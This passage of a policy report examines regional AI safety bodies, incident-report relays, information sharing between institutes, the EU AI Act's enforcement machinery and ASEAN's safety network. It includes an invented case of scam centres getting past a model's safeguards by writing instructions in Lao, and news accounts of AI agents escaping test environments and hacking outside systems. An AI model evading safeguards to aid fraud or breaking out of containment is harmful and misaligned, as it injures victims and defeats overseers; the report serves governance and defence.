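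Knowledge of how people use AI locally is also hard to pool. Eticas audited a child-welfare system that gave risk scores to 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. The model mostly detected poverty, and it often scored children unlike any in its training data. A standard test at a regional laboratory would probably have missed both problems. To find such problems, an evaluator needs the country's records and some idea of how its social workers use the scores.

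Confidentiality limits even the sharing of test results. A company that lets one government test an unreleased model may not want eleven governments to read the report. *AI Safety Institutes* points out that findings about a model may be commercially sensitive or affect national security, and that the institutes work under different legal mandates.

Experience in the Pacific suggests caution about pooling. *Regional Service Delivery among Small Island Developing States of the Pacific* (Dornan and Newton Cain, 2013) was the first comprehensive study of shared services in the region. The two researchers reviewed the literature on all 20 schemes they could identify and interviewed people involved in many of them. The results fell short of what advocates, including aid donors, had hoped for. The researchers attribute this to the difficulties of voluntary cooperation, made worse by differences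 between the islands, domestic politics and doubts about accountability.

Dornan said in RNZ's *Academics advise new approach to Pacific pooling resources* that regional bodies should advise national ones instead of delivering services themselves. One example was help with negotiating contracts, which small governments can't easily get at short notice. The same could work for AI. Before a health ministry buys a chatbot, a regional adviser could help it insist on access for testers and on results in the languages its patients speak. The Pacific schemes did not involve AI, though, and regional bodies in aviation, health and other technical fields may be a closer comparison.

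### Objections to a regional tier

Regional bodies that work by consensus can be slow. CSIS raised this concern about the Network, and it applies equally to a region whose governments disagree about technology or distrust each other. If eleven foreign ministries have to approve a warning, it may arrive too late. Governments can avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance which technical messages staff may send without political approval, and by letting willing members start projects without the rest.

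Regional bodies can start small. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025) proposes that ASEAN settle scope and definitions before moving on to training and pilot projects. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) suggests starting with a temporary working group. A small pilot might come before the definitions, since governments can take years to agree on them.

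The host country may also end up in charge, because it would probably supply the building, many of the staff and perhaps the computers. The Network's joint testing exercises give some reason to worry about this. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues compiled 29 records of what members did in the three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but there is no public record that it ran any models itself. There is also no public record that Canada ran models in any of the three exercises, so a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country chose its role.

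The study proposes conditions that a region could write into its founding agreement. Each participant would lead part of the testing, including the scoring, and have direct access to models and computing power under written terms lasting several years. Participants could publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. These conditions would limit the host's influence more than a rotating chair would. However, eleven teams with their own access to models cost more than one team in the host's capital, so a region may have to give up some of the savings from pooling to keep the arrangement fair.

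Duplication is a more mixed problem. Araujo and colleagues report the criticism that safety institutes may repeat the work of existing organisations, such as standards bodies, and a regional tier would add another layer. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* describes the reply that overlapping mandates are not necessarily bad. Theories of polycentric governance, in which several centres share authority, support this reply because the centres can try different approaches and provide some backup if one fails. The argument is convincing when two laboratories check each other's results, but much less so when an official has to report the same incident to a hub, the Network and the UN on separate forms.

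A well-paid hub could also draw specialists away from its weaker members. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad. Whether a hub makes this worse depends on where its staff would otherwise have gone. If it hires ten people and seven would have left for California or London, the region keeps seven specialists while national ministries lose three. If all ten would have stayed, the hub has only moved them from their ministries. Letting staff work from their home countries would help, as would secondments with a guaranteed return.

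Some would rather spend the money on national institutes. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) argues that a national institute would provide expertise and institutional backing for India's own testing tools and keep the country involved in international discussions. India can afford one, since its national AI programme has a budget of about $1.25 billion. The argument is much weaker for a country of a million people, which might do better to fund one or two good officials and share the rest of the work with its neighbours.

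Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a more basic objection. They think the main problem in poorer countries is a lack of funded demand, since nobody is required or paid to evaluate AI systems already in use. In their view, capacity follows demand. If they are right, a regional training centre could produce evaluators whom nobody hires. But their own work also suggests that regional bodies could create demand. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned their organisation's audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts when patients in Brazilian hospitals will get worse. Regional development banks could make such evaluations a condition of their funding, which would create work for newly trained evaluators.

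The case for a single global body is strongest for tests whose results are the same everywhere. Whether a model can break into a well-defended network hardly depends on where the testers live, so it would be wasteful for eight regions to build their own versions of AISI's cyber range. Regional bodies are better suited to tests in local languages because each has fewer languages to cover. A global body could hire the speakers, but it would need them for hundreds of languages, and its members would have to agree on which to test first.

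## How information on local risks could reach global bodies

Knowledge about AI risks in a region can come from testers who speak the local language, and also from banks, hospitals, police forces and victims, who may notice problems that nobody thought to test for. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it. Its examples of deployment risks include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. A model that passes every frontier safety test can still cause these harms.

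Reports of such harm have to reach someone who can act on them, often the developer in another country. A regional relay could work in six steps, much as health alert systems do:

1. Someone detects a problem.
2. A national office writes an incident report.
3. The office checks the report and removes sensitive details.
4. A regional office compares it with reports from neighbouring countries.
5. The regional office delivers its findings to a global body or the developer.
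6. A warning or a fix comes back down the chain.

### A hypothetical case: scam centres adopt a new AI tool

Criminal groups run scam centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) cites a UN estimate that hundreds of thousands of people work in the region's centres, many of them trafficked. Americans alone lost an estimated $3.5 billion to these groups in 2023. Ee and Kraprayoon warned that AI would let scammers clone voices and talk to many victims at once.

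The following case is invented. Several centres start using a voice agent built on an American company's model. It phones people in Thai, Vietnamese and Malay, poses as a tax official and talks them through a bank transfer. The model refuses to do this when the criminals' instructions are in English, but complies when they are in Lao.

A Thai bank notices that a dozen customers have transferred money after similar calls. The callers answered instantly, never lost patience and used the same odd phrase. Meanwhile, Thai police interview a man who has escaped from a scam centre across the border, and find some of the instructions for the calls on his phone. The police do not know how many people have lost money, and the bank is unaware that AI was involved.

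The national contact point combines the two accounts in an incident report, which gives the dates, languages and losses, the model if the police have identified it, and how sure the office is of each point. Staff then check with the police that a machine made the calls, since a well-trained human team could follow the same script.

Next, they remove the victims' names, the bank's name and anything that could identify the man who escaped. But the developer needs the exact instructions and the times of the calls to find the accounts responsible, so the office writes a restricted version for the developer and a shorter one for neighbouring countries.

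Vietnam has already reported similar calls to the regional office, without an explanation, and Malaysia has reported three cases with the same odd phrase in translation. The use of the same script in three languages suggests that the centres share a tool. The regional office asks its other members to look for the phrase and sends the restricted version to the developer.

The developer searches its records, closes the accounts and finds that instructions in Lao also get around its safeguards against other kinds of fraud. It fixes the weakness and tells the regional office, which sends banks a description of the script. The office also warns police that the centres may switch to an open-weight model, which no company can turn off. If they do, a good description of the script may protect more people than the developer's fix.

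Each participant holds a different part of the story:

| Level | What it knows | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, police or victim | The calls, the payments and how the centre works | Whether other institutions have seen the same thing |
| National office | How separate domestic cases fit together | Cases in neighbouring countries |
| Regional office | Patterns across borders and languages | Which accounts are using the model |
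| Developer | Account records and how its safeguards work | What happened to the victims after the calls |
| Global body | Similar reports from other regions | How the criminals work locally |

Local knowledge would also improve later tests. Ee and Kraprayoon want evaluations of hacking and persuasion to account for the creativity and constraints of organised criminals in the region. They mention an early demonstration in which AI agents completed only 36% of scams without human help. That figure is out of date, and even at the time it would have understated the danger from a scam centre, because staff there can take over when the agent gets stuck.

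A government might prefer not to report scam centres on its own territory, particularly if local officials profit from them. A regional office that accepts reports only from governments would then receive none from the country with the most information about those centres. The office could also accept reports from banks, charities and researchers, but its member governments would have to agree to this in advance.

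### Combining weak signals

A regional office is most useful when no single country has enough cases to be sure that something has changed. Suppose five countries each receive an average of four reports a month of calls like these, and the new tool adds three in each country, making seven. If the number normally varies randomly around four (in a Poisson distribution), a country will receive seven or more reports in about 11% of ordinary months, so a busy official could reasonably ignore the increase.

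The regional office sees 35 reports in a month when it would normally expect 20. Chance alone would produce a total that high in only about 0.15% of months, or roughly once in 56 years. The five countries' combined reports are therefore strong evidence of a new problem, although no single country's reports are.

This only works if the countries categorise reports in the same way. If Vietnam records these calls as tax fraud and Malaysia records them as impersonation, nobody will add them up. The calculation also assumes that ordinary reports rise and fall independently in each country. A tax deadline or a television programme about scams could increase reports everywhere at once, so staff should read some of the reports before they announce a new threat.

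### Lost reports and a direct route

A report can be lost at any handover, because an official may be on leave, misjudge it or send it to an address that nobody checks. If a national office and a regional office each pass on 90% of the reports they receive, only 81% (0.9 × 0.9) reach the global body.

The scam case has six handovers. The report goes from the bank to the national office, then to the regional office, then to the developer, and the warning comes back through the same offices. If each handover succeeded 90% of the time, the bank would hear back only about 53% of the time. People who never hear back may also stop reporting.

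Urgent reports may therefore also need a direct route to the developer or global body. If the direct route works 90% of the time and fails independently of the main route, at least one copy arrives with probability 1 − (0.19 × 0.1) = 0.981. However, the two routes have to be separate from the start. If both begin at the same national office, and that office acts on only 90% of reports, no later step can raise the overall success rate above 90%.

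Having recipients confirm receipt is easier than adding the direct route. If a sender who gets no reply tries again, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, each step succeeds 99% of the time. Two steps then deliver 98% of reports, about as many as with the direct route. A direct message would still be faster, which matters when people are losing money every day.

However, a direct route to developers skips the regional comparison and perhaps some of the checking. Developers would soon ignore these reports if every bank sent one for every suspicious call. It would make sense to keep the direct route for serious, ongoing harm, and to send the regional office a copy of each report.

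Some proposals would already have developers report directly to governments. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers of frontier models notify a government agency within 24 hours of an incident. The agency could then coordinate emergency containment and would have legal authority to investigate the cause. This would warn the agency's own country quickly, but other countries would still depend on the agency to tell them. The EU has reporting duties in law, but regional bodies elsewhere could not impose such a deadline themselves.

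### What institutes can share

Information also has to come back from the institutes that know most about the models. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American institutes should send to the rest of the Network. She thinks sharing would have three benefits for them. Agreement on standards would spare companies from conflicting demands and give them less reason to move to countries with weak rules. Openness would make other members more willing to cooperate. Institutes could also contribute sooner if they did not have to repeat the same work.

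The main risks of sharing information are that companies stop trusting an institute that passes on their secrets, and that leaks help rival states or criminals. Thurnherr suggests that institutes ask two questions about any information that seems worth sharing: whether it could include a company's confidential information, and whether it could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security if it leaked. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is yes, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, they should decide case by case.

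She applies this to the main kinds of information:

- **Share by default:** lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and definitions of an AI incident
- **Decide case by case:** early research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed test methods, and test results for models already in use
- **Withhold by default:** access to unreleased models, test results for those models, proprietary details such as model weights, and reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies

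Thurnherr calls the framework provisional, and the ratings are her own judgements. The framework is written from the point of view of the two institutes, so it does not address what a country without an institute most needs to know. Even so, the list of things to share by default would help a new regional office a great deal, because the office could adopt the definitions and software without negotiating access to anything secret.

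The same two questions apply to information sent upward. In the scam case, the instructions in Lao could help other criminals if leaked, so only the developer and perhaps one trusted institute should receive them. The script that victims hear contains no company secrets, and criminals already have it, so every bank in the region can have a copy.

Most sensitive reports can be split this way. Thurnherr herself suggests that the institutes could share less detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. A regional office doesn't need to know exactly how hackers entered a company's network to warn its members that someone may have stolen a model.

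She also mentions that too much sharing can leave every institute using the same methods and missing the same problems. A regional office that relied entirely on British tests would have this weakness, and its own reports would be one way to find what those tests miss. Preparing information for others also takes staff time, which is harder to spare in an office of five people than in one of 100.

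The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute addressed the wider question of disclosure in a July 2026 post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*

### Access to unreleased models

A regional body could send excellent reports and still get no early access to models in return, because the developer has to agree to such access and its home government may object. Britain had this problem in 2026, even though its AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly tests the leading models.

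In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American officials judged them secure. A later Bloomberg report, carried by NDTV Profit as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, adds that Anthropic had not given AISI the latest version of its Mythos model or explained why.

The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October, Rozen reported for Reuters in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* that American developers could again give AISI early access. She cited the Telegraph and described the earlier instruction as a request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change a day later. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

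Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, and he said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring it about. A regional office would have much less influence in Washington. It would also be asking on behalf of several governments, some of which the United States might trust less than others. Under Thurnherr's framework, even the Network's members would not get access to unreleased models by default.

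The relay would rarely need early access to models, since scam centres use models that they can already buy or download. The relay would do better to ask each developer for a named contact who has to reply within a fixed time, research accounts for released models, and confirmation that a reported weakness has been fixed. Early access would help a region prepare for new abilities, but the region could also prepare by testing each model in local languages in the week of its release.

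Reports from a region can be useful to developers. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that prompts in less common languages can get around a model's safeguards, so people anywhere can exploit a weakness in one language. A company that wants to stop fraud in English therefore has a reason to care about a report in Lao. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that companies provide computing credits to support safety research in the region, which seems fairer than receiving reports and giving nothing in return.

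### Current proposals for incident reporting

Several proposals for sharing incident reports appeared in autumn 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments or broke into other organisations' systems. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that one OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website with health insurance statistics. In the same article, Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How called for communication channels that stay open even when competition is intense.

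Of the main proposals, only the September call published by the President of the Republic of Finland gives regional organisations an explicit role in reporting, but it does not specify who should collect the reports. Support for the call has grown to 32 states and the European Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. France has joined since September.

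UN Secretary-General António Guterres first proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks in September, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust*. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked governments to develop it within a year, with independent oversight, Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. The framework would cover common safety measures, coordinated testing and independent evaluation of frontier models. Developers or governments would also report serious incidents across borders, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

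The framework would not be a treaty or a regulation, and neither the United States nor China has yet shown any sign of committing to it. Guterres has not given regional bodies a role in the reporting system. But he told the summit that a UN-supported capacity-building network has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Some of those centres could perhaps also act as contact points, if governments gave them the staff and the authority. A proposed UN fund for capacity building might help pay for this. It aims for about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the hosts' closing statement names no donors.

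Amandeep Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, told a cybersecurity conference in Singapore on 13 October that sharing information about incidents "cannot be done through ad hoc arrangements". He pointed to Guterres's framework as a possible permanent mechanism. He wants every country to have a minimum safety infrastructure, whether it builds, borrows or buys AI. He focused on national capacity and did not propose a regional tier.

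Sean Cairncross, the American national cyber director, disagreed at the same conference, arguing that international institutions move too slowly for modern cybersecurity and that "trusted and willing partners" should lead. His concern about speed is reasonable, and it would apply to a relay with many approval stages. But under his approach, countries with few trusted partners would get the warnings last, and criminals could keep using the same tool in those countries.

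Also on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing advanced AI systems with hacking abilities. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* reports that the scientists want every security incident in which containment fails to be reported to the body, which would eventually publish the reports.

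A public registry would help regional bodies, even though the letter does not mention them. They could read the reports, translate them and warn their members. However, the registry would cover a narrow kind of incident. It would exclude the scam case, because the tool never escaped from a test environment and its users paid for it and gave it instructions. It would also exclude most of Orembo's examples.

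On 28 October, at an online meeting of leaders, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a small pilot for reporting AI incidents, the proposal that best fits a relay. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that countries would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to exchange it securely.

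Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see serious failures. He wanted to use the pilot to learn from near misses, in which nobody was harmed. Common categories would allow weak signals from several countries to be combined, and reports from users would add cases like the scam tool.

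He also suggested that small groups of countries "across regions" take the lead. He seems to mean willing countries from different parts of the world, so the suggestion doesn't give existing regional bodies a role. ASEAN AI SAFE could still volunteer to run part of the pilot, and Singapore would be well placed to propose this when it chairs ASEAN.

All of these systems would need people to write and receive the reports. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If a global registry accepted reports only from national teams, it would receive very few from the poorest countries. A regional office could take reports directly from banks and hospitals in those countries until the countries have their own teams.

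## The European Union: a regional body with legal powers

The European Union has written most of a regional body's functions into law. Its AI Act requires member states to name contact points and developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The EU AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network, enforces the developers' duties. The Office offers the best evidence so far of what a regional body can do, but its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only began on 2 August 2026.

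The EU can do this because its 27 member states have given it power to make laws for them all. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the usual basis for common rules in the EU's single market. Article 88 of the Act gives the European Commission sole power over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office.

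### The Act after the 2026 amendments

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. They postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

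The start date for enforcement on general-purpose models did not change. However, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows this and the other articles as amended.

### Contact points and the AI Board

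Article 70 requires each member state to choose one of its market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products on sale, as its single contact point for the Act. The Commission publishes a list of these contact points. Every two years, member states must also report how much money and how many staff their national authorities have, and whether these are adequate.

The amendments gave the contact points a more specific job. Suppose Latvia's regulator suspects that an American company's chatbot, built on the company's own model, does not tell users they are talking to a machine. With some exceptions, only the AI Office can now enforce the Act when the same company makes the model and the system. Under Article 75(2a), the regulator can send the Office a reasoned request through Latvia's contact point. The Office then has up to four months to announce that it will act or explain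 why it won't.

Latvia can no longer act against the company alone, but it gains the right to an answer from an office with much more influence over the company. Four months would be far too slow for an urgent warning, so relaying incidents would need a different procedure.

Each member state has one representative on the European Artificial Intelligence Board under Article 65, regardless of its size. The AI Office provides the secretariat but cannot vote. The Board advises the Commission, shares expertise between countries and helps identify the training national staff need.

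### The scientific panel and its alerts

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel for two years, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or if it thinks a model belongs in the Act's strictest category, general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

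An alert must give facts and reasons. After informing the Board, the Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate the model itself (Article 92) or ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it (Article 93). This route does not depend on governments, so the experts can raise a problem that no national regulator has noticed.

### Incident reports

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and to national authorities "as appropriate". Serious incidents include deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to health, property or the environment.

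Article 73 sets up a separate reporting procedure for high-risk systems. The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident, but only 10 after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened, and that authority immediately tells the Commission. The article formally applies already, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has little effect for now.

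Osborne Clarke's text of Article 75(1a) shows that the amendments also left a possible gap. If a high-risk system falls under the AI Office's sole control, the provider reports to the Office instead. The Office must then inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which for many American companies would be Ireland. If the system had unlawfully rejected job applicants in Croatia, this provision would not require the Office to tell the Croatian authority. The Office would probably do so anyway, but another regional body would be wise to require it.

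Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 provides for sharing reports with the Network or with countries outside the EU. The AI Office may learn of a dangerous failure long before Kenya or Malaysia does, and whether it warns them will depend on its own judgement and on the Act's confidentiality rules.

### Testing support for national authorities

Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one "testing support structure" but sets no deadline for doing so. The structure must give national authorities technical or scientific advice when they ask for it. Member states can also hire experts from the scientific panel under Article 69, and the amendments tie the fees to what the Commission pays.

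Article 75(3) may be more useful to a small country. Suppose a Slovenian firm builds a recruitment tool on a Californian developer's model, and the Slovenian regulator suspects that the tool discriminates. The regulator can investigate the firm but may not be able to get the information it needs about the model from the developer. It can then ask the AI Office to enforce access to that information, and the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This help will matter most once the high-risk rules apply.

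The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says that enforcement depends partly on member states appointing national authorities and giving them enough resources. Even with binding deadlines, the EU has had trouble getting all of its members ready.

### Staff and money

The AI Office has about 145 staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Only 37 of them work in A3, the unit that supervises the most advanced models, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which cites Politico. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the number at 36. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which may be the same team counted differently.

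Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff, although it has no law to enforce. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand its team to 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Dagens PS attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match salaries at AI companies. Unit A3 also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. According to tportal, the official who took over in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but had not worked directly on AI safety.

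Still, the staff numbers are a good reason for member states to pool supervision. If the 27 states had divided these 37 officials equally, each would have had one or two people to supervise OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

The Office started with €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing budgets, according to CFG. That was set-up funding in 2024 and is a poor guide to its current spending. The amended Article 64 entitles the Office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. The Commission must review by August 2028 whether the Office needs more resources and stronger powers.

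### The first months of enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models who break the rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts, which is the 3% for any company with worldwide turnover above €500 million.

The Office began with formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than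 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The Office has also opened several channels for information from sources other than governments. People can submit complaints, employees can report their companies confidentially, and firms that build on a general-purpose model can report suspected violations by its developer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Other regional bodies could copy these channels cheaply, but employees would need legal protection to use them safely.

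### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious case began just before the enforcement powers took effect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

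Both companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes reporting incidents. The Commission could not yet fine them, so the threat of an immediate penalty does not explain their openness. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed the code and X has signed only the chapter on safety and security. If a Meta or X model had escaped, the EU might have learned less about it.

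In October, the Office sent the companies formal questions about the incidents. It had found their voluntary explanations insufficient, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. The scientific panel had met on 9 October, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the Office acted on the panel's advice.

The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. More than two months after the disclosures, it was still relying on the companies for this information. Reports from affected organisations, sent through national contact points, would have let it check the companies' answers.

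The Act may not cover these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to a model under test. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official told journalists that the rules do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, and gave Hugging Face as an example.

Article 55 may help the Commission, because it requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The companies could reply that this duty begins only when the model goes on sale. But the exemption would be of little use to them if they were testing models they already sold in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

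On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings, findings or fines.

The case could become a trade dispute. After the EU fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump threatened that the bloc would pay "a very big price", according to Soares. The case could also take time away from other risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Office not to spend all its resources on hacking and loss of control, Dagens PS reports. The Office has fewer than 40 people working on the most advanced models, so a long fight with two large companies could easily crowd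 out its other work.

### Two seats for France

France has its own seat in the Network and also shares the EU's, and the two members make different contributions. In 2024 CFG described a French evaluation centre run by Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement laboratory. The centre was to design new evaluations, provide the infrastructure for them and run regular testing campaigns. France has since written advice for the Network on testing with limited resources.

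The AI Office has done technical work, including the cybersecurity tests in the third joint exercise, and also brings experience of enforcing a law on AI. France may be freer to discuss national security, because Article 2(3) of that law leaves the subject to the member states.

The arrangement is a little unfair to the other 26 member states, which have only the shared seat. France gets two chances to influence what the members test, although it does not get two votes because the Network works by consensus.

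Europe's double seat is a helpful precedent for other regions. An African or Southeast Asian body could ask to join without Kenya or Singapore giving up its place. Existing members have already accepted this arrangement for Europe, which would weaken any objection that it gives some regions too much weight.

Smaller member states can express their views through the Board. Article 66 allows it to advise the Commission on international matters and to contribute to cooperation with authorities outside the EU. The Office must also consult the Board before evaluating a general-purpose model. However, the Board's advice is not binding, and Articles 65 and 66 do not require the Office to consult it before a Network meeting or report back afterwards. Smaller states therefore have little control over what the Office tells the Network.

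### Is the EU a good model for other regions?

The main argument for following the EU's example is that its AI Office can demand access to AI models by law. Britain's AISI depends on agreements with developers, and in 2026 it temporarily lost early access to American models because the US government objected. The AI Office can also demand access on behalf of all 27 member states, most of which could never have negotiated it alone.

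This advantage has limits. If the American government told developers to withhold a model from the EU, the Commission could fine them or keep the model off the European market, but then European users would lose it too. The Office has no power to make a company offer its best model in Europe.

The case against copying the EU is stronger for enforcement. Other regional organisations have no equivalent of Article 114, and their markets are often worth less to AI companies. If a regional law costs €20 million a year to follow, a developer that earns €1 billion a year in the region will comply, but one that earns €10 million there may leave. The region's strict rules would then apply to fewer models.

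Money and staff would also be harder to find elsewhere. The EU is rich and already had a large civil service, yet it struggled to hire specialists and had to delay part of the Act. CFG suggested in 2024 that a new scientific institution might do the technical work better than an office that also enforces the law. A region without enforcement powers would at least avoid the conflict between the two roles.

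But much of what the AI Office does for member states needs neither fines nor a large market:

| EU arrangement | Does it depend on binding law? | What another region could do |
|---|---|---|
| List of national contact points (Article 70) | No | Publish a list and test it regularly with trial messages |
| Deadlines for answering national authorities (Article 75) | Not for the regional office's own replies | Promise an answer within days for urgent reports and weeks for others |
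| Expert panel that can raise alerts (Articles 68 and 90) | Only for the investigation that may follow | Let experts send alerts to all members and the developer |
| Testing support (Articles 69 and 84) | No | Keep specialists on call at a fixed fee |
| Incident reports by developers (Article 55) | Yes | Ask developers for voluntary reports, and collect others from banks, hospitals and the public |
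| Access to models, with fines for refusal (Articles 92 and 101) | Yes, and on a market that developers want to keep | Make access for testers a condition of government contracts |

The voluntary versions would be weaker, especially in the last two rows. A developer can ignore a request for an incident report, and a government contract only gives access to the systems that governments buy. A voluntary body also couldn't make its members appoint contact points, which even the EU did not manage on time. But a region could set up the first four arrangements with a small staff and an agreement between ministries, without waiting for a treaty.

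## Southeast Asia: a voluntary network of governments

Southeast Asia's governments chose from the start to make the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) voluntary, and it has no power over AI companies or its own members. Leaders adopted its founding declaration in October 2025, but as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had formally opened. The network therefore provides more evidence about how hard it is to set up a regional body than about what one can achieve.

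ASEAN's eleven members are Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and Timor-Leste (Xinhua, *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines*, 2026). They include one of the world's richest countries and several of Asia's poorest.

### From Malaysia's proposal to the leaders' declaration

Malaysia promoted the ASEAN AI Safety Network during its year as chair of ASEAN. The digital ministers endorsed it in Bangkok in January 2025. Malaysia's Ministry of Digital then led a feasibility study and consulted the other members (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, 2025). Leaders adopted the declaration at a summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025.

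That was fairly quick for an agreement among so many governments, and Malaysia's chairmanship probably helped. Each chair picks a set of "priority economic deliverables" to secure during its year, and Malaysia put the network on its list. But the chair changes every year, and the Philippines chose its own 19 deliverables for 2026, according to the statement that ASEAN (2026) issued after its May summit in Cebu. It was mostly interested in using AI to help small firms and health services.

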